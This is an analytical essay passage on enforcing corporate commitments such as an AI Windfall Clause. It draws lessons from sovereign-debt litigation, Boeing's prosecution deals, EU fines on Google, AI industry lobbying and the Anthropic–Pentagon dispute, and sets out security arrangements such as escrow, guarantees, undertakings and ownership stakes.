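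Economía Digital's *Los acreedores de laudos renovables registran una sentencia contra España* (2026) reports that Spain's creditors registered a judgment in the American host venues' courts before the 2026 football World Cup. The creditors also tried a version of NML's tactic. Eurocontrol, the European air-traffic agency, collects fees from airlines and passes a share to Enaire, Spain's air-traffic operator. Blasket, an American fund, got €75 million of that money frozen. Ponce de León's *La justicia belga da la razón a España por el impago* (2026) reports that a Belgian court lifted the freeze in October 2026. Pursuing money through an intermediary therefore helps a creditor only if the court with power over the intermediary is willing to use that power.

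Under a separate English ruling, the buyer of an award made under the World Bank's investment rules can't enforce it against Spain in England, according to WilmerHale's *Court of Appeal Rules that ICSID Awards Cannot be Assigned or Enforced* (2026). An investor who can't afford to pursue payment for ten years will therefore find fewer buyers for its claim. The contract behind a Windfall Clause could avoid this problem by expressly allowing the claimant to sell its claim.

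Venezuela's state oil company had a large asset under American jurisdiction: Citgo, a refiner it owns through a holding company in Delaware. In 2018 Crystallex, a Canadian mining company with a $1.2 billion award against Venezuela, persuaded a federal court that the state controlled its oil company so closely that the two counted as one debtor. The court could then order the sale of the holding company's shares. Other creditors also sought payment from the sale, and in November 2025 the judge approved a $5.9 billion bid from Amber Energy, an affiliate of Elliott, the owner of NML. In January 2026 Amber seemed close to completing the purchase (Blum, 2026, *Paul Singer’s Elliott positioned to win Venezuela’s forced sale of Citgo Petroleum*).

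It still hadn't done so by December. Venezuela's side argued on appeal that an appearance of bias tainted the sale order, though Law360's *3rd Circ. Questions Claims Of Bias In $6B Citgo Sale* describes the judges as sceptical. Gold Reserve, another mining company with a claim against Venezuela, has asked the Delaware court to cancel the sale and reopen the bidding, citing Citgo's recovery and a bid of $12.13 billion (Mann 2026, *Miner Asks US Court to Reopen Citgo Auction*). Varela's *Tribunal de apelaciones de EEUU confirma la validez de los bonos PDVSA* describes creditors who had been pledged a controlling stake in Citgo's parent in advance. These creditors did not need to prove that Venezuela and its oil company were the same debtor.

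Argentina's other major case ended differently. In 2012 it nationalised the oil company YPF without making the offer to minority shareholders that the company's rules required. Two groups of former shareholders sued in New York with money from Burford Capital, which finances lawsuits for a share of the winnings. Judge Loretta Preska awarded them $16.1 billion in 2023 and later ordered Argentina to hand over its YPF shares. An appeal court overturned the award in March 2026, as Punto Biz's *Juicio YPF* (2026) recounts, and the shareholders petitioned the US Supreme Court on 30 September. Preska has since vacated her judgment and closed the case, according to MercoPress' *Argentina awaits the Supreme Court after the YPF case is closed* (2026). Law360's *Ex-YPF Investors Take Argentina To ICSID Over 2012 Seizure* reports that investors have also started a treaty arbitration. Argentina's refusal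 to hand over the shares looked defiant in 2025 but seems prudent now that the award has been overturned.

### A firm in Argentina's place

A firm has no sovereign immunity, so courts can seize its offices, data centres, bank accounts and shares in other companies wherever they recognise the judgment. A judge can also order garnishment, which makes someone who owes the firm money pay the firm's creditor instead. Garnishment can reach an AI firm's income, which comes from customers, often through cloud providers, app stores and card companies with property in many countries. A state's main income is tax from its own residents, which no foreign court can divert.

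This greatly affects how quickly a creditor can collect. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion is roughly $185 million a day. A creditor with a $1 billion judgment who could intercept a tenth of that would collect the full amount in about eight weeks. The firm in the Windfall Clause example had $5 trillion in profit and therefore at least that much revenue, so a tenth of its receipts for the year would cover the $488 billion it owed.

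Creditors may struggle to reach even a tenth. New York's highest court held in 2014 that freezing a debtor's accounts at a bank's New York branch does not freeze its accounts at the same bank's branches abroad. The creditor, Motorola, had lent about $2 billion to a Turkish family's phone company and spent well over a decade trying to collect from the family. The banks in NML's case could also do without Argentina's business. If a bank or a cloud provider depended on the windfall firm's AI, it would probably still obey a court order, but it would have a strong reason to ask a government to get the order lifted.

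A firm can also avoid its creditors in ways that a state cannot. Argentina could not become a new legal entity or transfer its territory to one, so it still owed the same debts after 15 years and several presidents. A firm can assign its patents to a foreign affiliate or send cash abroad. In 2017, for example, Google legally moved about €20 billion through a Dutch company to Bermuda to save tax. The weights of an AI model are easier to move than patents or cash because they are a file.

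Creditors have some legal remedies against a firm that tries to put its assets out of reach. Most American states give them about four years to undo a transfer made to keep property from them. If the firm that owes the money owns the affiliate, a creditor can go after the affiliate's shares, as Venezuela's creditors did with Citgo, and needn't prove that the two companies are really one. This does not work against a parent or sister company, which is how Chevron's Canadian subsidiary stayed out of reach of the Ecuadorian claimants. If the firm dissolves, Delaware law requires it to provide for claims it knows about, and creditors can for a time recover money it paid to shareholders. Unpaid creditors can also push a firm into bankruptcy, where a trustee can take over its management, an option Argentina's creditors did not have.

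The threat of exclusion from credit is stronger against some firms than others. A reputation for default would hurt an AI company that still has to raise money for computing power, and lenders would worry that a judgment creditor might seize its assets before they could. But a firm with $5 trillion in annual profit doesn't need lenders. As with Bulow and Rogoff's country with a fund abroad, only sanctions on its property and income would matter to it.

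A contract could adapt the equal-treatment clause to forbid the firm to pay dividends or buy back its shares while it owes anything under the Windfall Clause. American companies pay most of their dividends through the same clearing system that Griesa's order covered, so a judge could stop the payments without having to find the firm's assets. Shareholders would then press the firm to pay its debt, which the holders of Argentina's new bonds could not do to Argentina. Shareholders could still gain from a rising share price, so the clause would be weakest against owners who can wait for their money.

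All of this works only if the courts where the firm keeps its property are willing to act. Finnish bailiffs are trying to collect more than €25 billion from Russia and Gazprom, its state-controlled gas company, according to Kommersant's *Yle сообщила о попытках взыскать с РФ и «Газпрома» в Финляндии* (2026). The largest claim, for €16.4 billion, is against Gazprom's export arm, over gas it stopped delivering to the German energy company Uniper and other European customers in 2022. Gazprom denies breaking its contracts. The Finnish broadcaster Yle expects the creditors to recover only a small part, because there is too little Russian property in Finland to seize. Most of Gazprom's wealth is in Russia, where its creditors can expect no help from the courts.

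## When the overseer does not want to enforce

A firm can also escape a binding commitment because the official who could enforce it does not want to. Prosecutors, regulators and attorneys general mostly choose their own cases, and courts rarely make them bring one. In the breach inequality, this lowers p, the chance of paying, at no cost to the firm. If a company has a 90% chance of paying if its overseer sues, and the overseer has a 50% chance of suing, p is 45%.

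An overseer may choose not to enforce a commitment because it needs the firm. The tobacco states have a mild version of this problem, since their income depends on cigarette sales. The US government's need for Boeing is much greater.

### Boeing's three agreements

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The pilots did not know how Boeing had changed a flight-control system. Prosecutors alleged that two Boeing employees had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft and pilot training, about the change. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and suspended the case the same day under a deferred prosecution agreement. Under such an agreement, a company admits the facts, pays, and promises to reform, and prosecutors drop the charge if it complies.

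Boeing's agreement with the Justice Department looked unusually easy to enforce, because the company had confessed in writing and had given prosecutors sole authority to decide whether it was in breach. In January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. That May the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to build a proper programme to prevent fraud, according to the case history in its *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

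Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December, partly because it let Boeing veto the government's choice of monitor. In May 2025, under a new administration and weeks before the trial was due, the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute.

| Agreement | Criminal charge | New penalty | Who checks Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred prosecution, 2021 | Filed and suspended | $243.6 million | Boeing reports on itself |
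| Guilty plea, 2024 (rejected) | Conviction and probation | $243.6 million | A monitor, subject to Boeing's veto |
| Non-prosecution, 2025 | Dropped | $243.6 million | A consultant Boeing hires |

The Justice Department's *Government Status Report* (2025) values the last deal at more than $1.1 billion. But Boeing spends $455 million of that on its own compliance and safety, and the Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) counts such spending from July 2024, when the failed plea deal had already required it. The other $688 million goes to the Treasury and the victims' families, and is less than four days of Boeing's 2024 revenue.

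The prosecutors said that the agreement secured money and reform at once and avoided the risk of losing at trial. They added that Boeing had improved its compliance and that the FAA had put full-time inspectors in its factories. Families of more than 110 victims supported the deal, wanted some settlement before trial, or did not oppose it. Some wrote that each new hearing revived their grief.

Other families wanted a trial. They objected to the lack of a monitor and the size of the fine, and argued that Boeing was buying its way out of a conviction. They also feared that prosecutors could never revive the charge, because the time limit for bringing it had passed.

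O'Connor agreed with much of this but dismissed the case anyway. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he called the claimed risk of losing at trial "unserious", given the signed confession, and found that the deal failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. But a judge must presume that prosecutors act in good faith and may not refuse a dismissal just because he thinks it unwise.

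The families lost their appeal in March 2026. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Fifth Circuit held that it had no power to review the dismissal and that the families' challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement. Their lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late. The court refused a rehearing in May (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

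The families were probably wrong about the time limit. The appeal court read the 2025 agreement as letting prosecutors bring the charge again if Boeing breaks it. So the agreement is enforceable, but only by the department that has just declined to enforce the previous one.

The department's reasons for giving up are harder to establish. Fortune (2025) noted that a conviction could have put Boeing's status as a federal contractor at risk. In 2024 Boeing was already discussing with the Pentagon how to keep its contracts after a guilty plea. The University of Bath's *Boeing’s fraud case* (2024) argues that the government depends on Boeing too heavily to exclude it, and notes that in 2006 the Air Force cited a "compelling business interest" in letting the company settle an earlier case and keep bidding. Two months before the 2025 deal, the Air Force had chosen Boeing to build its next fighter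 aircraft. The prosecutors gave none of this as a reason, and a change of administration may explain their decision as much as dependence does.

### Tariffs against fines

An overseer that is willing to act may face pressure from another state. On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act while Washington was preparing new tariffs (Euronews, *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*, 2026). The US Trade Representative said the same day that the fine created uncertainty for the US-EU trade deal. President Trump promised that Europe would pay a "very big price" (AFP, *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine*, 2026). He said the United States would open an investigation under Section 301, a trade law that allows it to impose tariffs on countries whose practices it judges unfair (Ingham, *Trump orders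 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*, 2026). He had just decided to impose duties of at least 10% on goods from about 60 countries (Bloomberg, *Trump vows fresh tariffs on EU*, 2026).

The threat was far larger than the fine. The EU sells the United States roughly €530 billion of goods a year, so each extra percentage point of tariff would cost about €5.3 billion annually, six times Google's one-time fine. Much of that would fall on carmakers and winemakers, who have no dispute with Google and good reason to ask Brussels to stop.

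The Commission fined Google anyway, and it had done so before. In September 2025 it postponed a fine over Google's advertising business for a few days after the EU's trade commissioner objected, then imposed it. Trump threatened a Section 301 investigation, but the Commission did not withdraw the fine. Pressure may still have made the fines smaller, but they are usually far below the legal maximum, and nobody outside the Commission knows what they would have been without the threats.

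Canada gave way much faster. It had passed a 3% tax on the revenue of large technology companies, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and two days later Canada dropped it. About three quarters of Canada's exports go to the United States, compared with about a fifth of the EU's. The leading Western AI companies are American, so a foreign overseer that tries to hold one to a promise should expect the same kind of trade pressure if the White House takes the company's side.

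### Changing the overseer or the law

Companies can also try to influence who oversees them. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By the end of that year it had raised $125 million for the 2026 elections. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, who had sponsored a state law that makes large AI developers publish safety plans. Meta put $20 million into a separate committee for California's state elections.

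Political spending can be a good investment for a company that regrets a promise. For the company that owes $20 billion, spending $125 million on politics pays if it lowers the chance of having to pay by two thirds of a percentage point. For the $488 billion Windfall Clause debt, lowering that chance by one percentage point is worth nearly $4.9 billion. The industry is not united, though. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

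Firms would gain more from a federal law that overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. In the same executive order he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its proposals for a law overriding the states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California's SB 53 was still in force in September, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it.

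The case for one national rule is serious. A model is the same product in every state, and a start-up that has to follow fifty sets of requirements will run up legal bills that a giant would hardly notice. Without a federal law, the strictest large state in effect regulates the whole country, including people who can't vote there. Supporters also worry that differing state rules would slow American companies in their race with China. The 2025 ban was a poor answer because it would have removed the state rules without putting a federal one in their place. Even a good federal rule would have a drawback if only one overseer could enforce it, because nobody else could step in when that overseer was reluctant.

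An override would probably not affect contracts. Federal law stops states from regulating airlines' prices and services, but the Supreme Court held in *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995) that passengers could still sue an airline for breaking its own promises, because the airline had imposed those duties on itself. By that reasoning, California could still enforce its memorandum with OpenAI. The 2025 ban also exempted general laws that treat AI like anything else, so California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack, which relies on such laws, might have survived it too.

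States can also become reluctant to enforce commitments without any outside pressure. California got OpenAI to promise to stay in the state, which suggests how much it wants to keep the company.

### How fast a willing state can move

Governments that want to act often do not need to go to court first. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, starting three days after the second crash. In January 2020 Boeing put the cost at more than $18 billion, over twenty times what it paid in penalties and to the families under the 2021 agreement. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, effective immediately, and Nvidia warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion. Neither company had time to file a court challenge before its order took effect.

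The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, moved nearly as fast. The military was using Anthropic's model Claude under a contract that barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from the court's opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on the 26th. Five days later Hegseth formally declared its products a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove them within 180 days.

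Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had acted illegally. The government had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and had banned defence contractors from any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Lin called the evidence for these measures "slim" and found the designation to be "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

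The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to pause the other designation, and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision lets the government punish companies for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.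 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The department has a reasonable argument about its own purchases. Writing for a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military cannot rely on a vendor that keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system. Any customer may refuse to buy on those terms, but telling other companies to stop dealing with the vendor is much harder to justify.

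Losing the contract alone would hardly have hurt Anthropic, since it was worth up to $200 million, about a day's revenue at the company's third-quarter pace. A government can hurt a rich company far more by targeting its business with other customers. Here the government did so because Anthropic kept a pledge about how its technology should be used. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. The same powers could force a company to keep a safety promise, but an AI company deciding whether to make such a promise now has to consider that its government may punish it for keeping its word.

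### Enforcers who do not need permission

An overseer's reluctance to enforce matters less when other overseers can act. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after its second crash, and the EU followed on the 12th. The FAA said that same day that it saw no basis for grounding the plane, but reversed itself on the 13th. By then most of the world had stopped flying the plane, and American regulators could no longer treat the decision as theirs alone.

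If five overseers each had an independent 30% chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts would be 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. Real overseers are less independent. A tariff threat affects all 27 EU countries at once, and a federal override would bind all 50 states. American states are still hard to silence together, because voters in most of them elect their own attorney general. In 2025, forty attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against the ten-year ban. OpenAI now faces California, Delaware, Alabama and the Federal Trade Commission over the same hack, so persuading any one of them to drop the matter would achieve little.

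Private claimants can sue without an official's consent. Epic pursued Apple for years because it wanted to sell games on iPhones, regardless of the Justice Department's view. The Boeing families could not make prosecutors enforce the agreement, but they could sue over the deaths, and the 2025 deal bars Boeing from using its payments to the families against them in those suits. In August 2026 an Illinois jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer killed in the second crash, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. Such claims compensate people for harm that has already happened, so they would do little to enforce a promise to test a model before release.

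Public attention helps most where officials have to vote or stand for election. It probably helped defeat the ten-year ban, and it helped turn Uruguay's government back towards fighting Philip Morris. It did less for the Boeing families, who had years of press coverage, a sympathetic judge and a signed confession. The decision belonged to unelected prosecutors, and the law gave everyone else only the right to be consulted.

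## Securing the promise before the firm is rich

A counterparty depends less on courts and willing officials if it already holds something the firm will lose by breaking its promise. Security is money, shares or other property that a firm puts beyond its control to guarantee that it will keep a promise. A firm is most willing to provide security early, when it wants a merger approved and the windfall still looks remote.

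### How much money the firm would have to lock up

The holder of an escrow is neutral, usually a bank, and has written instructions about who gets the money and when. Take again the company that owes $20 billion, has an even chance of never paying and would spend $1 billion on lawyers. Suppose it has put S billion dollars in escrow and forfeits that money if it defaults. The claimant still has to sue for the rest, so breach costs the company on average, in billions,

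S + 0.5(20 − S) + 1

With no escrow, the expected cost of breach is $11 billion, as before. With $10 billion in escrow it is $16 billion, still less than the $20 billion debt. Breach stops being cheaper only when the escrow, S, reaches $18 billion, or 90% of the debt. The company gains only on the unsecured part, half of which it expects to keep. To deter breach, that gain must not exceed the $1 billion in legal costs, so the unsecured part can be at most $2 billion. In the terms of the breach inequality, leaving out reputation, S must be at least D − L/(1 − p).

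Other terms can reduce the cash the company has to lock up.

| Arrangement | Cash needed in escrow |
|---|---|
| Escrow alone | $18 billion |
| A court would award 1.2 times the debt | $14 billion |
| A court would award 1.5 times the debt | $8 billion |
| The company also forfeits $10 billion of its own shares | $8 billion |
| Those shares, and an award of 1.2 times the debt | $4 billion |
| The chance of collecting rises to 80% | $15 billion |
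| The chance of collecting rises to 90% | $10 billion |

The rule against contractual penalties would probably stop a private contract from multiplying the debt by 1.5, though legislation can multiply damages, as American antitrust law does by tripling them. Shares can substitute for cash only while they hold their value. If the $10 billion of shares fell by 30%, the company would need $11 billion in escrow instead of $8 billion.

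Judging by the last two rows, the cheapest security may be an enforcement fund that the firm pays for when it signs. If $100 million for auditors and lawyers raised the chance of collecting from 50% to 80%, it would replace $3 billion of escrow.

Escrow is expensive because the firm can't invest the money in its own business. If the $18 billion earned 4% in government debt but could earn 10% in the business, the firm would give up about $1.1 billion a year. A badly drafted escrow can also fail. If the holder may release the money only when both sides agree, the firm can refuse, and the claimant still has to sue. The instructions should name an event that the holder can check for itself, such as a missed date.

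### Bank guarantees

A firm that doesn't want to lock up cash can pay a bank to guarantee the debt. At an annual fee of 1%, an $18 billion guarantee would cost $180 million a year, and the bank would probably lend the firm less for other purposes.

A guarantee's usefulness depends on its wording. Google's guarantee to the European Commission let it wait for its appeals to end before paying. Under an on-demand guarantee, by contrast, the bank pays as soon as the claimant presents the right document, and the firm has to dispute the claim afterwards. In *Edward Owen Engineering v. Barclays Bank* (1977), an English company had agreed to build greenhouses in Libya and had provided a guarantee for a tenth of the price. The Libyan customer failed to arrange payment as agreed but still demanded the guarantee money. The Court of Appeal held that the bank had to pay unless it knew of clear fraud. This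 protects claimants well, but a firm will resist giving an on-demand guarantee to a counterparty it doesn't trust.

Regulators sometimes excuse a firm from outside security because it looks rich. American law makes coal companies guarantee the cost of restoring the land they mine, and Wyoming let Alpha Natural Resources do this with its own promise to pay, known as a self-bond. In 2015, with coal prices down, the state asked Alpha to replace $411 million of self-bonds with outside security. Alpha went bankrupt without doing so, and Wyoming settled for a priority claim of $61 million, about 15% of that amount. A self-bond would protect a state no better against a firm that could pay but refused.

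### General Electric's missing jobs

Agreed damages can work without a lawsuit if both sides can count the shortfall. In 2015 the American company General Electric bought the energy business of the French company Alstom and promised to create 1,000 net new jobs in France by the end of 2018. The Local's *US giant General Electric faces millions in penalties over French jobs pledge* (2018) quotes the French labour minister saying the contract set a penalty of €50,000 for every job not created.

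Demand for gas turbines then fell. A minister's answer in the Assemblée nationale's *General Electric Belfort* says that GE had added 425 jobs by mid-2017 but only 25 by the end of 2018. GE did not contest the penalty. BusinessWorld's *GE to pay penalty if it falls short of French job pledges* reports that its new chief executive, Larry Culp, confirmed in October 2018 that GE would pay, and Thomas (2019) reports that the finance ministry announced the €50 million payment the following February. The formula would have given €48.75 million for 975 missing jobs.

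The penalty was too small to change GE's behaviour. The Irish Times' *France fines GE €50m for failing to deliver promised jobs* puts the cost of the Alstom purchase at $10.1 billion, so the penalty was about half a per cent of that. An industrial worker in France costs an employer roughly €60,000 a year, so paying the penalty was cheaper than employing a thousand unneeded people for a year. GE said that it had "met its contractual commitments with the State", which would make paying the penalty another way of keeping the promise.

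The money went into a fund to rebuild local industry, but the fund has not replaced all the jobs GE failed to create. Bigot (2026), in *Reliquat du fonds Maugis*, says the fund has paid out €32 million of the €45 million meant for companies around Belfort, GE's main French site, and has created slightly fewer than 500 jobs. That is at least €64,000 a job, more than GE paid for each one it failed to create. Bigot is the local member of parliament and wants the rest spent before the 2027 election, so he has a reason to stress the shortfall. But on his figures, France collected the full penalty within weeks of the deadline and seven years later had about half the jobs GE promised.

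### Counting staff at Arm

Britain changed its takeover rules after Kraft, an American food company, bought Cadbury in 2010 and abandoned promises it had made during the bid. Since 2015 a bidder has been able either to state an intention, which it may drop if it explains why, or to give a "post-offer undertaking", which it must keep.

The Takeover Panel's *Post-Offer Undertakings and Intention Statements* (2014) sets out the rules for undertakings, the binding promises made during a takeover bid. An undertaking has to be precise enough for an outsider to assess, and can't depend on the directors' judgement. A bidder needs the Panel's consent to rely on any escape condition, and normally can't rely on one that it triggered itself. The bidder must send the Panel regular reports signed by a director. The Panel can also make it hire and pay an independent supervisor, who takes instructions from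 the Panel. The Panel can ask a court to enforce the undertaking, but it wanted early warning of breaches because they are harder to undo than to prevent.

SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, was the first to give such undertakings, when it bought the Cambridge chip designer Arm for £24 billion in 2016. Conventus Law (2016) reports that SoftBank promised unconditionally to at least double Arm's British staff within five years and to keep its headquarters in Cambridge, and that the accounting firm Grant Thornton became the supervisor. City A.M.'s *How SoftBank won "national interest" backing from Theresa May* reports that SoftBank also had to keep the share of technical staff at about 76.7%, so it couldn't reach the target by hiring only non-technical staff.

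Arm started with 1,749 British staff and therefore needed 3,498 by autumn 2021. ITPro's *ARM hires 1,000 staff after SoftBank buy-out* reports 2,173 at the first annual count. *Arm committed to hire 490 UK staff by September next year* (2020) reports 3,004 a year before the deadline, up only 262 in twelve months. Arm then hired about 500 people in the final year and passed 3,500. The faster hiring that year suggests that the deadline mattered, though Arm's business was also growing.

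SoftBank kept its promise, but the undertaking lasted only five years. By October 2022, after it had expired, Arm had cut about 700 British jobs, or 40% of those it had added, according to UKTN's *Arm cuts 40% of UK jobs created by SoftBank’s 2016 pledge* (2022).

Few bidders volunteer post-offer undertakings. Financier Worldwide's *The emergence of post-offer undertakings under the Takeover Code* (2019) found only three cases in more than four years, all in bids worth over £5 billion. Comcast, an American media company that bought the broadcaster Sky, went further than the others by signing a separate deed that extended its funding of Sky News from five years to ten. An AI company could promise a minimum number of safety researchers in the same way, though a headcount wouldn't show whether the company listened to them.

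### Vetoes and guardians

A party that holds a veto can block a decision without having to prove a breach. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the US government made its approval conditional on a "golden share", which pays no dividends but lets the government block certain decisions. These include closing plants, moving the headquarters, and cutting the $11 billion that Nippon Steel had promised to invest, according to *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* in the *Harvard Law Review*. S&P Global reports that the conditions forbid closing the Granite City steelworks in Illinois before June 2027 and any other plant before June 2035.

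The government's veto was tested within three months, when U.S. Steel announced that it would shut Granite City, putting about 800 workers at risk. The government used the veto to stop the closure (Paoli, 2025). Had it needed to sue, the plant could have closed before the case was decided. Licence conditions have a similar advantage, since an authority can withhold or suspend permission without first winning a case. Vetoes and licence conditions both restrict what a firm can do instead of taking its money. Both also depend on an official who wants to use them, and a president could give up a veto in exchange for something else.

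AI companies have private guardians instead. The OpenAI nonprofit holds special stock, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of that company's directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that a single special share would give Anthropic's seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If that reading is right, the trust is useful mainly when those insiders disagree with each other. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust.

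### Making the Windfall Clause an ownership stake

A firm cannot secure a Windfall Clause with cash when it signs, because it doesn't have the money yet. If it had an even chance of escaping payment and faced $1 billion in legal costs, it would need to put $486 billion in escrow to remove the gain from defaulting on one year's payment of $488 billion. That is more than the shareholders' capital of JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, so a bank guarantee would not work either.

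The contract could make the firm deposit money as profits arrive, at about $41 billion a month. The claimant would notice a missed deposit within weeks, but the deposits would secure only the amount owed to date. A contract can also bring payment forward when a firm raises money. Under Anthropic's settlement with authors whose books it had copied, a $450 million instalment falls due in September 2027 or 30 days after a qualifying funding event, whichever comes first, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

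Shares suit the problem better, because a firm can issue them before it is rich and they become valuable only if it succeeds. In the 2060 example, the firm owes 9.8% of its profit, so a foundation that already owned a tenth of the firm would have about the same claim. As an owner instead of a creditor, it would not have to persuade a judge that a windfall was coming, and it could sell some shares if the firm paid no dividends.

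Giving away ordinary shares would be expensive, however, because they also carry a claim on ordinary profits. Giving away a tenth of a firm worth $1 trillion would immediately cost its other owners $100 billion. A special class of shares that pays out only from profits above 0.1% of world output would cost about as much as the clause itself, roughly $650 million if the chance of a windfall is 1%.

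OpenAI has already swapped a promise of this sort for shares. It used to cap its investors' returns, with everything above the caps going to the nonprofit. In the October 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit gave up that claim in return for a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth some $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The nonprofit now owns something valuable even if OpenAI never earns a windfall, but it will probably get far less than it would have under the old terms if OpenAI earns trillions.

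A firm can still strip a shareholding of its value in two main ways. One is to dilute it by selling new shares to insiders for less than they are worth. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion has 100 shares, and the foundation owns ten, worth $100 billion. If the firm sells its founders 100 new shares for $1 billion each, a tenth of the current value, it will be worth $1.1 trillion but have 200 shares, and the foundation's ten will be worth $55 billion. Selling the new shares at a fair price would cost the foundation nothing, so the contract should forbid cheap sales to insiders or give the foundation extra shares to make up for them.

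The firm could also move its profit by licensing its best model cheaply to a company that the founders own, which would leave the foundation's tenth worth very little. Delaware law gives minority shareholders some protection against such deals, which creditors mostly lack, but the 2025 changes weakened it. The foundation would be better protected if it held shares in the parent company and could veto deals with insiders.

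The contract can also name an accountant or panel to calculate the profit each year, an arrangement called expert determination, which is much cheaper than a trial. The firm could withhold records, so the contract should let the expert use the claimant's figures if that happens.

### Investors and outdated terms

Investors may prefer a rival that has made no such commitment. The clause costs a trillion-dollar firm less than 0.1% of its value when the chance of a windfall is 1%, but more than $32 billion, or about 3%, when the chance is 50%. A firm that waits until a windfall looks likely will therefore find it harder to sign.

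Exempting new investors would remove their objection, but the clause would lose most of its effect. Suppose a firm with 80 shares promises half of its windfall profits, then issues 10 shares that are exempt. The promise now covers 80/90 of the profits, and the effective rate falls from 50% to 44.4%. A start-up that raises money many times and pays its staff in new shares could reduce the promise to almost nothing without breaking it.

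Bova and colleagues suggest a clause that takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no firm is at a disadvantage. In their model, a firm can develop AI faster by being less safe. The winner's safety is its chance of avoiding a disaster, and it equals the winner's lead over the next firm divided by its "enmity". Enmity is how bad the winner considers a rival's victory, on a scale where a disaster is 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.6, the winner's safety is about 0.33.

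If all the firms now pledge half the prize to causes that they mind funding only a little, at 0.2 on the same scale, a rival's victory hurts them less. Effective enmity falls to 0.33 and safety rises to 0.6. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.33 to 0.54 and a loser's from 0.13 to 0.36, even though the winner gives away half the prize. The model assumes that a disaster would destroy the prize for everybody and that the winner pays what it pledged, so it helps answer the investors' objection but doesn't address enforcement.

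Terms written early may also fit badly later. Nvidia's chip profits, for example, already reach a bracket of the Windfall Clause meant for transformative AI. GE based its jobs pledge on turbine demand that later disappeared. A contract that nobody can revise will eventually produce absurd results, and the firm can then argue, with some justification, that the terms no longer make sense.

Revision is dangerous for the claimant, though, because the firm will probably be much stronger by the time it asks for changes. A critic of OpenAI's structure told Fortune that he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement because the agreement was making a share sale difficult. The parties could let an independent panel adjust the definitions and brackets within limits set at signing, while the claimant keeps its shares and any escrow stays locked. The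 firm would have to offer the claimant something in return for any larger change.
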